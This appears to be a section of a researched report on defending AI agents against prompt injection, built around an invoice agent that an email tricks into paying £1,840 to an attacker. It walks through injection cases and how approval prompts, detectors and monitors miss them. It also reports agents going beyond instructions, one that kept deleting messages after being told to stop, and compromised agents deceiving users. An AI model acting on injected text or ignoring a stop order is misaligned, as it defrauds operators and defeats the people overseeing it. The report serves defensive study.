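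With GPT-4o as the agent's model, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent. On Agent Security Bench, another set of tests, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. In these tests the software automatically approved every expansion of the agent's permissions, which the researchers chose as a worst case. When a person reviewed each expansion on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Most of the remaining failures on Agent Security Bench involved a malicious tool whose name and description closely resembled those of a legitimate one, and Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell the two apart.

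Progent guarantees only that the agent's actions are ones the list permits. Like any other permission check, it allows a permitted payment even if an injected instruction prompted it. It also does not address injections that change only what the agent writes, such as a summary that wrongly tells a clerk an invoice has been approved.

### Dangerous combinations

Reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time can miss a danger that arises only when they are combined. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison describes one such combination: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can get an agent with all three to find private data and send it out, but this theft fails if the agent lacks any one of them.

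EchoLeak and the GitHub attack both depended on this combination. Suppliers usually respond to such attacks by blocking the channel through which data leaves. They can't do that for a user who connects one company's mail tool to another's web tool through MCP, because the combination exists only on that user's machine. The channel can also be hard to notice, like the image address in EchoLeak or a link offered to the user.

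The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it is of little use for assessing the £1,840 payment, where the attacker wanted money and had no use for the ledger. An agent can also delete files on a stranger's instruction without sending anything anywhere.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more of these cases by widening the third item. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change something or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check. The invoice agent currently has all three, and its operator could remove any one of them.

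| Property given up | What the invoice agent becomes | What the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy input | It reads mail only from suppliers the company trusts | New suppliers have to wait for a clerk |
| Sensitive systems and private data | It sorts invoices without seeing the ledger or the bank | It can neither match invoices nor pay them |
| Changing things or communicating | It prepares payments for a clerk to approve | The clerk's time |

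The last row is close to Microsoft's Payables Agent. The first row is weaker than it looks, because an intruder may be using a trusted supplier's mailbox.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) objected to Meta's diagram because it marked as "safe" the combination of untrustworthy input and the power to change things. An agent with no private data can still do damage if it reads strangers' text and acts on it. He added that an exception for that combination would undermine the rule's simplicity, which is most of its appeal. Meta describes the rule as a supplement to least privilege. It also expects the rule to fit some agents badly, such as those that run in the background with nobody available to approve their actions.

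Counting properties by session is also a problem for agents with memory. The rule treats a new session as clean because it starts with a fresh context window, but the invoice agent that saved a stranger's claim to memory on Monday loads it again on Thursday. An operator who follows the rule would have to count that memory as untrustworthy input, even if the agent opens no email that day.

### Keeping content away from the plan

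An operator who can't remove any of the three can try to control how they connect. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can meet this standard reliably, and offer six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

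| Design | How it might handle invoices | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed menu, such as "show overdue invoices", and never sees the result | Mislead the clerk who reads the result |
| Plan, then execute | The model lists its calls before reading anything | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice | Get its own file wrongly classified |
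| Dual model | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads the email without any tools | Make an extracted value wrong |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools | Make a value in the program wrong |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's request from the window before the model writes its reply | Act through the retrieved material, since this design targets injections in the request |

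The map-reduce row uses the researchers' own example, an agent that searches a folder for the month's invoices and sends them to the accounts department. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly counted as an invoice. An attacker could achieve the same by putting a real invoice in the folder, so the injection gains them almost nothing. Whether a file is an invoice is a yes-or-no question, and few tasks can be reduced to one so neatly.

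The three designs either fix a plan or program in advance or keep the planner from reading untrusted content. They protect the choice of calls better than the values passed in those calls. For a payment, most of the danger is in the values.

### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which builds on the dual-model design Willison proposed in 2023 and adds a check on the values used in the planned steps. The DeepMind researchers found a gap in Willison's design. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. If someone has tampered with the notes, the model that reads them may return a different address. Every planned step then runs in the right order, but the document goes to the wrong person.

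In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepts the criticism and explains how CaMeL closes the gap. Suppose a clerk asks the invoice agent to pay the latest invoice from supplier 4471.

1. A privileged model receives the clerk's request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the language Python, which might look like this:

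```
email   = get_latest_email(supplier=4471)
invoice = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", email)
pay(supplier=4471, amount=invoice.amount, account=invoice.account)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program a line at a time. It fetches the email and tags it as outside material.
3. A quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number in a fixed format. It has no tools, and the privileged model never sees its answer.
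4. The interpreter tags both values as coming from the email.
5. Before making the payment, the interpreter compares the tags with the operator's policy. If the policy requires account numbers to come from the ledger, the interpreter refuses the call or asks the clerk.

The email can't add a step to the program, because the program was complete before any model read the email. The email can supply a false account number, but that number is tagged with its origin. If the program had taken the account number from the ledger, the system would have made the payment without asking for confirmation.

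In the £1,840 case, the agent had first copied the false number into the ledger. CaMeL could catch this too if the policy covers changes to bank details. But if the policy allows the change and the ledger doesn't store the tag, the next morning's program will read the number as trusted company data. The same thing happens when an agent's memory loses its source labels.

The amount is harder to protect than the account. The company learns what it owes from the invoice, so a useful policy has to accept amounts from emails. The operator can require the amount to match the order, but then the £40 delivery charge is again an exception that someone has to settle.

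*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) examines dual-model agents formally. If the plan is fixed, an injection can't add calls and can only make an answer wrong. In an example without tags, the quarantined model copies confidential notes into a reply, and the agent sends the reply as planned. Tags can prevent that leak, but tags that follow only the data don't prevent leaks in every plan. If the plan branches on an answer, the branch taken can reveal something about the notes even though no tagged value leaves the system.

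Another limitation is that CaMeL checks its policies against one call at a time. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which adds a logic for describing sequences of events, notes that such policies can't naturally express properties of a whole run. "Every invoice eventually gets paid or goes to a clerk" is one such property, and no single call can violate it. CaMeL's developers also acknowledge that somebody has to write and maintain the policies. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, says that anything requiring end users to think about security policies makes him nervous.

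### The least trusted input

CaMeL's tags are an example of information-flow control, which labels data by source and blocks actions that depend on data with the wrong label. Its basic rule is that a result is no more trusted than its least trusted input. Write T for trusted, U for untrusted and ⊔ for combining two labels. If *z* derives from *x* and *y*, then

label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*), where T ⊔ U = U.

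Suppose an email lists a £40 delivery charge, and the invoice agent adds it to a £600 order from the ledger. The £640 total is untrusted, even though most of it came from the company's own records.

Confidentiality works the same way, with a label that lists who may read the data. If the clerk, the auditor and the finance director may read the ledger, and the clerk, the auditor and the warehouse staff may read the delivery note, only the clerk and the auditor may read a summary of both.

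The rule is deliberately cautious, and it becomes too restrictive when software applies it to a context window. If the planning model reads the email itself, everything it produces afterwards has the email among its inputs. Even a later payment to an unrelated supplier counts as untrusted, so software that blocks untrusted payments will block every payment for the rest of the session. One sentence from a stranger can likewise make a summary of the whole morning untrusted, so Shah and Kathrotia suggest summarising trusted and untrusted material separately.

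*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which avoids much of this by hiding data from the planning model. When a tool returns something less trusted than the context window, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without seeing its contents. It can also open the variable, which CaMeL doesn't allow, but the model's context is untrusted from then on.

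FIDES offers a compromise for simple questions. A quarantined model reads the email and answers in a form the planner has fixed, such as yes or no, and FIDES includes that form in the answer's label. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits, so a yes or no carries at most one bit and a choice among eight carries at most three. An operator may decide that the agent can act on one bit from an untrusted email, because one bit is too little to contain an instruction. A wrong answer can still be costly if the question is whether the invoice is valid.

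Two policies block attacks by letting the agent take a consequential action only in a trusted context and send information only to people entitled to read it. Costa and colleagues tested these policies on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without the policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either. The checks therefore provide the security, while hiding data helps the agent complete tasks despite the restrictions.

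How much work it gets done depends on the comparison. This table gives the share of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

| Agent (GPT-4o, AgentDojo) | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, a basic agent completes 84 per cent of tasks without checks and 42 per cent with them, while FIDES completes 50 per cent under the same checks. Costa and colleagues report the 8-point gain over the basic agent with checks. FIDES completes 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent, partly because GPT-4o handles variables badly. With OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks, up from 41 per cent with GPT-4o.

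The result of zero successful attacks also depends on assumptions. FIDES treats the user, the operator's instructions and the tool descriptions as trusted, so its guarantee doesn't cover a hostile tool description like the one in the WhatsApp demonstration. Someone must also label the data correctly. The researchers could label as untrusted exactly those fields that the benchmark's attacks used, but an operator doesn't have a list of the fields that attackers will use.

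### Counting approvals

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, dispute the comparison with an unprotected agent. They argue that real products usually make the user approve consequential actions, so an agent that completes 84 per cent of tasks with unlimited approvals isn't a fair baseline for an agent that gets none. They propose counting the tasks an agent completes without asking anyone.

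On that measure, with OpenAI's o3-mini on AgentDojo, a basic agent that must ask before every consequential action completed 24.3 per cent of tasks. Checking labels, and asking only when a check failed, raised this to 35.5 per cent. FIDES reached 50.1 per cent, and the researchers' own agent, PRUDENTIA, reached 59.1 per cent with the same protection. PRUDENTIA's planning model receives the rules and labels, so it can plan around them, for example by not opening an email it doesn't need to read before making a payment. FIDES's planning model doesn't receive the rules, so it tries actions that break them.

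This comparison is right for a company that would otherwise have a clerk approve every payment, but a company that would have let the agent run freely still gives up a large share of its tasks.

The researchers also tested PRUDENTIA on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use websites. Attacks diverted the basic agent in 15 to 61 per cent of tests, depending on the model and the site, and never diverted PRUDENTIA. PRUDENTIA needed no approvals and completed at least as many tasks as the basic agent. But the users' tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, and information-flow control works best on tasks like these, which an agent can do without reading what strangers have written.

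### When the email has to decide

Sometimes a user wants outside content to determine the action. For example, a clerk may ask the agent to do whatever a supplier's email says is needed to release a delayed order. The agent has to read the email to plan this, but under FIDES's rules it can't take a consequential action after reading it. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed similarly required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and the checks blocked the resulting payment, as the researchers intended.

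*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from such cases. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, paired with planted instructions to make 560 attack tests. Every task forces the agent to change its plan partway through and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page's request to log in first. By the researchers' count, only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need a change of plan. In one of the others, the user asks the agent to pay a bill in a named file, so the agent can predict both tool calls, reading the file and making the payment, before it opens the file.

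| Defence (GPT-4o, AgentDyn) | Tasks completed, no attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool Filter | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

Tool Filter has the model choose the tools it will need at the start and removes the rest, so it tends to remove tools the task later requires. DRIFT also plans first, but a second check can allow departures from the plan. CaMeL completed no tasks here, so its perfect security score means very little. Progent had barely reduced task completion on AgentDojo, but with a larger set of tools it did not reliably set accurate permissions. By the later steps it was blocking nearly every useful action. It did better with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completing 25 per cent of tasks against 51.7 per cent for the undefended agent.

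AgentDyn probably overstates the problem for an ordinary office. It includes only tasks that need replanning, whereas most invoices an agent handles match their orders and need no replanning. It also tells agents to finish without asking the user to confirm anything, so the results don't show how these designs perform when a person can approve exceptions. AgentDojo's tasks, on the other hand, may suit fixed plans better than real work does. Even so, Costa and colleagues found that over 40 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks need different actions or answers depending on what the agent reads, though this definition is broader than a change of plan.

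Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, completed 55 per cent of AgentDyn's tasks with no outside limits, and about 9 per cent of attacks on it succeeded. That might be the better trade-off for a research assistant, but 9 per cent is far too high for an agent with a bank account. The figure also comes from a fixed attack, and adaptive attacks have defeated many published defences, including, as Kolluri and colleagues note, some that combine several methods. A check on labels is less vulnerable to adaptive attacks because it blocks a payment from an untrusted context however persuasive the email was.

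Several designs from 2026 let content influence the plan within set bounds. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends CaMeL to agents that call other agents. Untrusted data can affect which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but can't add a new one. The invoice agent's plan might be to pay if the invoice matches the order, query a difference of up to £50 with the supplier, and send anything larger to a clerk. A false email could lead the agent to take the wrong branch, but every branch would still come from the clerk's request.

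*Kaer* (2026) allows the plan to change after a step fails. An agent that may be hostile reports why the step failed, but it can only choose from a list of failure conditions that the developers fixed before deployment. It could report "order number missing" if that were on the list, but it could not pass on a sentence about a new bank account, because the planner receives only the chosen condition. The drawback is that the agent can recover only from failures the developers foresaw.

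PRUDENTIA relies on a person instead. If a trustworthy email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. With OpenAI's o4-mini on AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed 73.2 per cent of tasks using about 19 approvals in total, while FIDES completed 75.7 per cent using about 37. But an endorsement covers everything in the email, so if a clerk endorses the email with the false bank details, its label changes from untrusted to trusted and the software no longer flags the account number.

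The invoice agent's operator can avoid most of these choices by deciding in advance what an email may affect. An email may determine which order an invoice belongs to and the amount, within that order's limits, but not the bank account, which changes only after a clerk has called the number already in the ledger. This division isn't possible when the clerk simply asks the agent to do what the email says. The agent's authority then depends entirely on who wrote the email, so the software needs a reliable way to identify the sender.

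## Can human approval and live monitoring catch redirected actions?

Before the invoice agent pays £1,840 to supplier 4471, its software could ask a clerk, "Pay this invoice?" The clerk checks the invoice, finds a real supplier and the right amount, and clicks yes. The money still goes to a stranger, because the agent has already copied a false account number from an email into the ledger.

### What the approver needs to see

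Showing the clerk the exact arguments of the call wouldn't have helped, because they were only a supplier number and an amount. The clerk could have noticed the substitution only if the approval prompt had also shown the account and its source.

| What the prompt shows | In the £1,840 case | What the clerk could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The action | Pay an invoice | Nothing unusual |
| Its arguments | Supplier 4471, £1,840 | Nothing unusual, since both are correct |
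| The source of each value, including any the tool looks up | An account number the agent took from an email that morning | The account is new, and an email supplied it |
| The difference from the request | The clerk asked for payments, and the agent also changed a supplier's bank details | Nobody asked for the change |

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name all look right, but sending the file would break the user's totals-only instruction.

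The researchers tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers. Each volunteer used one kind and made 12 decisions, half of them about harmful actions.

| What the prompt contained | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The user's instructions and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
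| The same facts, with the consequence in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. In the example, the consequence statement would say that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows. This statement may have helped further, but the difference from the plain log could be due to chance. The statement made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of steps, as the £1,840 fraud does. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with either prompt.

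Hossain and colleagues also want software that records the agent's actions to supply the facts in the prompt, because a redirected agent might describe a bad payment as routine. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, only 2.7 per cent correctly identified attacks in which a compromised agent deceived them.

### Approval fatigue

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accept 93 per cent of permission requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 per cent according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would accept those too, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless.

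An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides better evidence. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, the text of one approval prompt in each session was replaced partway through with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. Even if these factors lowered the result, the true refusal rate would have to be far higher than 13.6 per cent to be reassuring.

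People without a software background did better in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to decide on every action still approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones. Some of these approvals may have been sensible. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, while only a fifth let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

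Many users eventually turn off permission prompts. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, so some of them have probably moved from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed.

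Software that learns from past approvals could make matters worse. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. For example, a clerk who has approved forty payments in a row may still want the next one to be checked.

### Who decides when to ask

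The NSA finds that MCP systems handle user approval inconsistently. Many implementations ask the user for consent twice, once to connect an account and again to authorise an action, but some have no way to codify these approvals. Consent can also become outdated, as in the WhatsApp demonstration, because users often don't learn that a server they approved has changed.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise that system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. If the invoice agent made that decision, an email that persuaded it to change a bank account might also persuade it that the change was too routine to need approval. The agencies want operators to classify actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and to require approval where an error would do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending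 data out of the network.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial products in May and June 2026 and found that users often had to choose between frequent prompts and automatic review that they couldn't see into and had little control over. ChatGPT's chat mode asked about every action that had a permission setting, and users couldn't approve any in advance. The researchers found no way to set browser permissions in ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser.

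### Detectors and monitors

An injection detector scans incoming content for instructions before the agent's model reads it. An action monitor compares what the agent is about to do with the user's request. The detector might flag the email with the false bank details, but a polite notice of a new account contains little that looks like an instruction. The monitor might flag the change to the ledger, because the clerk asked only for payments.

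Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026 and made the default on several plans in August, uses both. According to Anthropic, a detector scans tool results and adds a warning to the agent's context window if one looks suspicious. A separate model then checks riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, before they run. This model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so nothing written in either can lead it to approve an action.

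A monitor that never receives the email can't determine whether an account number came from the email or the ledger. It would check only whether the clerk had asked for payments, and the £1,840 payment would pass that check because the clerk had asked for them.

The check runs in two stages to limit false alarms. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, and the model then reasons more carefully about what the filter blocked. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the filter alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and both stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. But the second stage also released some dangerous actions, which raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands.

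OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option. The agent works freely inside a sandbox, and a second agent reviews its requests to act outside it. According to OpenAI's documentation, this changes who reviews the requests but doesn't give the agent more permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative breakdown of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four refusals and stopped to ask a person after the other three. Under manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

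The reviewer refused 99.3 per cent of artificial injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, stealing secrets or uploading data. It refused 90.2 per cent of a wider set that included deletion and tampering, although many of the extra misses weren't serious. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the system does not guarantee security, and testers found cases where it approved commands it should have refused.

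For its August article, Anthropic commissioned a test of both products from Trajectory Labs, which made 720 injection attempts against each model.

| Agent | Attack success rate without automatic review | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Three Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode, so their perfect score with it is weak evidence that auto mode works. The Codex result is better evidence for automatic review, which cut successful attacks on Codex by more than two-thirds. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model and used the same ones throughout, so the test doesn't show how well either product resists an attacker who adapts.

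An action monitor also needs good records. Hossain and colleagues built one that tracks which files the agent made from which data, and labels each action "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". When software blocked everything except "allowed" actions, one agent carried out harmful actions in 6 of 120 attacked runs instead of 52, and completed 100 of 120 harmless runs instead of 104. When part of the record was missing, blocking "unknown" actions cut completion of harmless tasks to 76.7 per cent. The researchers suggest sending "unknown" actions to a person, with a note of the missing evidence.

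*AgentShield* (2026) argues that when existing defences fail, nothing reveals that someone has hijacked the agent. It sets traps among the agent's tools to detect hijacking. A trap could expose an attack that the detector missed, but only if the redirected agent interacts with it.

### Nine alerts in a thousand

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Suppose a company's agents receive 100,000 tool results a day and ten contain an injection. A detector that flags 90 per cent of injections and 1 per cent of harmless results would catch nine injections and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9 per cent of its alerts would be genuine.

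In general, if *p* is the share of results that contain an injection, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

share of alerts that are genuine = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

Checking the alerts at two minutes each would take 34 hours, more than four people could do in a working day. Reviewers who dismissed every alert unread would be wrong less than 1 per cent of the time, and the testers' behaviour suggests that many would end up doing that. A better detection rate would hardly help, because even if the detector found all ten injections, only ten of the 1,010 alerts would be genuine.

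Reducing false alarms would help much more, as would interrupting a person only when a flagged result leads to a high-impact step, such as a payment, a change of bank details or an email to an outsider. Suppose 2 per cent of harmless results, flagged or not, lead to such a step, as do all nine detected injections.

| Policy | Alerts a day | Genuine | Share genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check every alert | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% |
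| Cut the false-alarm rate to 0.1% | 109 | 9 | 8% |
| Check only alerts that lead to a high-impact step | 29 | 9 | 31% |

In practice the model would ignore some of the nine injections. If it followed only three, a person would have 23 alerts to check, three of them genuine, and the other six injections would have caused no high-impact step. The last policy still misses the injection that the detector failed to flag. It also depends on which steps are listed as high-impact. Saving a note to memory looks harmless, but the note can cause a bad payment days later.

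Software can also reduce the time people spend on false alarms. When Claude Code's check refuses an action, the agent tries another way, and the session goes to a person only after three refusals in a row or twenty in total. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 per cent, 100,000 harmless actions a day would produce 400 wrong refusals, but the agent would handle most of them by retrying, and only a few would need a person's attention.

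### Approval for steps that can't be undone

The poor record of approval prompts is a reason to use fewer of them but keep those that come before irreversible steps. A payment to a stranger may be impossible to recover, whereas a wrong search wastes a few seconds. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its figures also suggest that people read some requests properly. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests, although they may reject a plan because they have thought of a better one.

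But fewer prompts don't guarantee more careful answers. Yan had a third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They then received 10.9 prompts on average instead of 18, and approved 66.8 per cent of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3 per cent in the group that decided on everything. The rules may not have caused the whole difference, because Yan didn't assign all of this group at random, and people who had chosen "never" for a category got no prompts for it.

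The invoice agent's operator could therefore stop asking for approval of payments to established accounts and ask only when a supplier's bank details change, which might happen a few times a month. The approval prompt would show the old account, the new one and the email that supplied it. The clerk would still have to phone the supplier for information that the email's author doesn't control, because careful reading can't provide it.

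### Stopping and undoing

Some redirected actions will get past every check, so the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend live monitoring and ways to interrupt and reverse a task. They acknowledge that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. A clerk watching the invoice agent would have had two minutes between the false payment and the next one.

An instruction to stop may not be enough either. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting messages from the researcher's real inbox and continued when told to stop. A dependable stop has to work outside the model, for example by revoking the agent's access to the mailbox. It should also block other ways of reaching the same result. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, since a clerk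 who refuses a change of bank details doesn't want the agent to look for another way to change them.

Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, most of them caused by mistakes rather than attacks. Where the outcome was known, 40 per cent of the harm was permanent, 29 per cent took substantial effort to repair and 31 per cent was easy to repair. People are more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly restored, so these figures probably overstate how often the damage is permanent.

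One file system saves snapshots as an agent works and holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them. In 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes seemed to the agent to fit its goal, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and needed less input from users.

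Staging works because the operator controls the files. The operator can extend it to some outside actions by delaying them, such as by holding any payment to a new account until the next day. Once the £1,840 has left, restoring the ledger corrects the account number, but the company has to ask the bank to recover the money.

Data is harder still to recover, because the recipient can keep a copy whatever the sender does. Zhong and colleagues write that "a leaked credential cannot be unread". The company can make a stolen password useless by cancelling it, but it can't do the same for a copy of the ledger, which contains its suppliers' names, prices and bank details.

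## Who is answerable, and what do laws and official guidance ask for?

The £1,840 has gone to a stranger, and the real supplier still wants to be paid. Even if the company can trace the false account number from the email to the ledger, it still has to settle who bears the loss. Five parties played a part in the payment.

| Party | What it could see | What it could have done |
|---|---|---|
| Author of the email | That the bank details were false | Not sent them |
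| User (the clerk) | The request, and any approval prompt | Little, unless the prompt showed the new account |
| Operator (the company) | The agent's permissions, the ledger and whatever logs it kept | Stopped the agent from editing bank details, or had someone phone the supplier |
| Model provider | Possibly the text the model processed, but not who owned the account | Trained the model to resist injections better, or added a detector |
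| Tool provider | The calls to its payment tool | Delayed payments to newly changed accounts |

Whoever wrote the email is the most clearly at fault, but the company may never identify them. In other cases the writer has done nothing wrong, as when a supplier asks for a copy of a contract and the agent sends it without the user asking it to. The clerk is easy to blame for making the request, but asked only for valid invoices to be paid. Users who turn off approval prompts are more responsible. Most serious disputes will probably be between the operator and the companies that supply the model and the tools.

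### Operator or provider

The company gave one agent a mailbox that anyone can write to, permission to edit bank details and a payment function. No vendor that provided only one of these parts could see the combination. The company could also have prevented the fraud cheaply by having a clerk phone the supplier, and it would have less reason to do so if someone else paid for the losses.

A ruling against Air Canada also supports holding the operator responsible. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information its online chatbot had provided, but the judge treated the chatbot as part of the airline's digital infrastructure and held the company responsible (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*).

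South and colleagues also discuss the law of agency, which determines when one party answers for another that acts on its behalf. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by an act it never authorised if an outsider reasonably believed that its agent had the authority. If injected text led a purchasing agent to order goods, an honest seller might rely on this doctrine, though the person who planted the text could hardly do so. But the doctrine developed for human agents, and South and colleagues are uncertain how courts will adapt it to AI.

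The Air Canada case didn't involve injected text, so it is only an indirect guide to how a court would rule on a redirected agent. It also concerns only what a company owes to outsiders, so a company that has compensated its supplier might still try to recover the money from the model provider.

Operators can argue that some failures are beyond their control. They can't retrain the model, and in the Claude for Chrome case only Anthropic could add the missing check that a click was real. A supplier can change a tool's description after the operator has approved it, as in the WhatsApp demonstration. Operators also need to know how a product fails before they can choose sensible limits for it.

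The best argument for making providers responsible is that they can fix a weakness once for all their customers. Few operators could test models against one another as Zscaler did with the fake software licence. Providers reply that even a model that resisted every injected instruction wouldn't have the information to identify supplier 4471's bank account. If providers had to cover every redirected payment, operators would have less reason to limit their agents' permissions.

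It seems fairest to place the loss on whichever party could reasonably have prevented the failure. That is mainly the operator for the £1,840 and Anthropic for the forged click. The rule is harder to apply when several parties could each have helped prevent the failure, so contracts should settle who is liable in advance as far as possible.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a US model law that 49 states have adopted according to South and colleagues, takes a similar approach to errors. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. A company that agreed to confirm new bank details by phone but didn't would therefore have a weak case for making its supplier bear the loss. It is unclear whether a court would count an injected instruction as an error of this kind.

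### Acting under the clerk's name

If the agent logs in to the payment system with the clerk's account, the log will show that the clerk paid £1,840 at 10.14. An auditor can't tell from the log whether a person or a program made the payment. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation. Outside services often can't detect it, for example when an agent operates a website through a browser.

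OAuth 2.0 is a widely used login standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account on another service. A calendar might use it to read someone's airline bookings. According to *AI Identity* (2026), OAuth assumes that the user consents at a particular moment and that authority passes only once, from one program to one service. But an agent may decide what to do after the user has consented, and may hand part of the job to another agent. Developers who use OAuth without modifying it end up either letting the agent reuse the user's token (a digital pass) or giving it a permanent key with broad access, and both make it harder to hold anyone accountable.

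An "on-behalf-of" token identifies both the clerk who delegated the authority and the agent using it. South and colleagues propose a fuller version with three tokens. The first identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

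A bank that received these tokens could confirm that the agent was acting for the clerk and refuse any payment outside the stated limits. If the delegation token had allowed payments only to a fixed list of accounts, the bank would have refused the £1,840 payment even though the email had deceived the model. South and colleagues want such limits written as exact lists of resources, which ordinary software can enforce.

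Under the scheme, users may have to sign in separately for each service, and the company that issues the identity tokens could track an agent's activity across all of them. Some limits also work only if the outside service enforces them.

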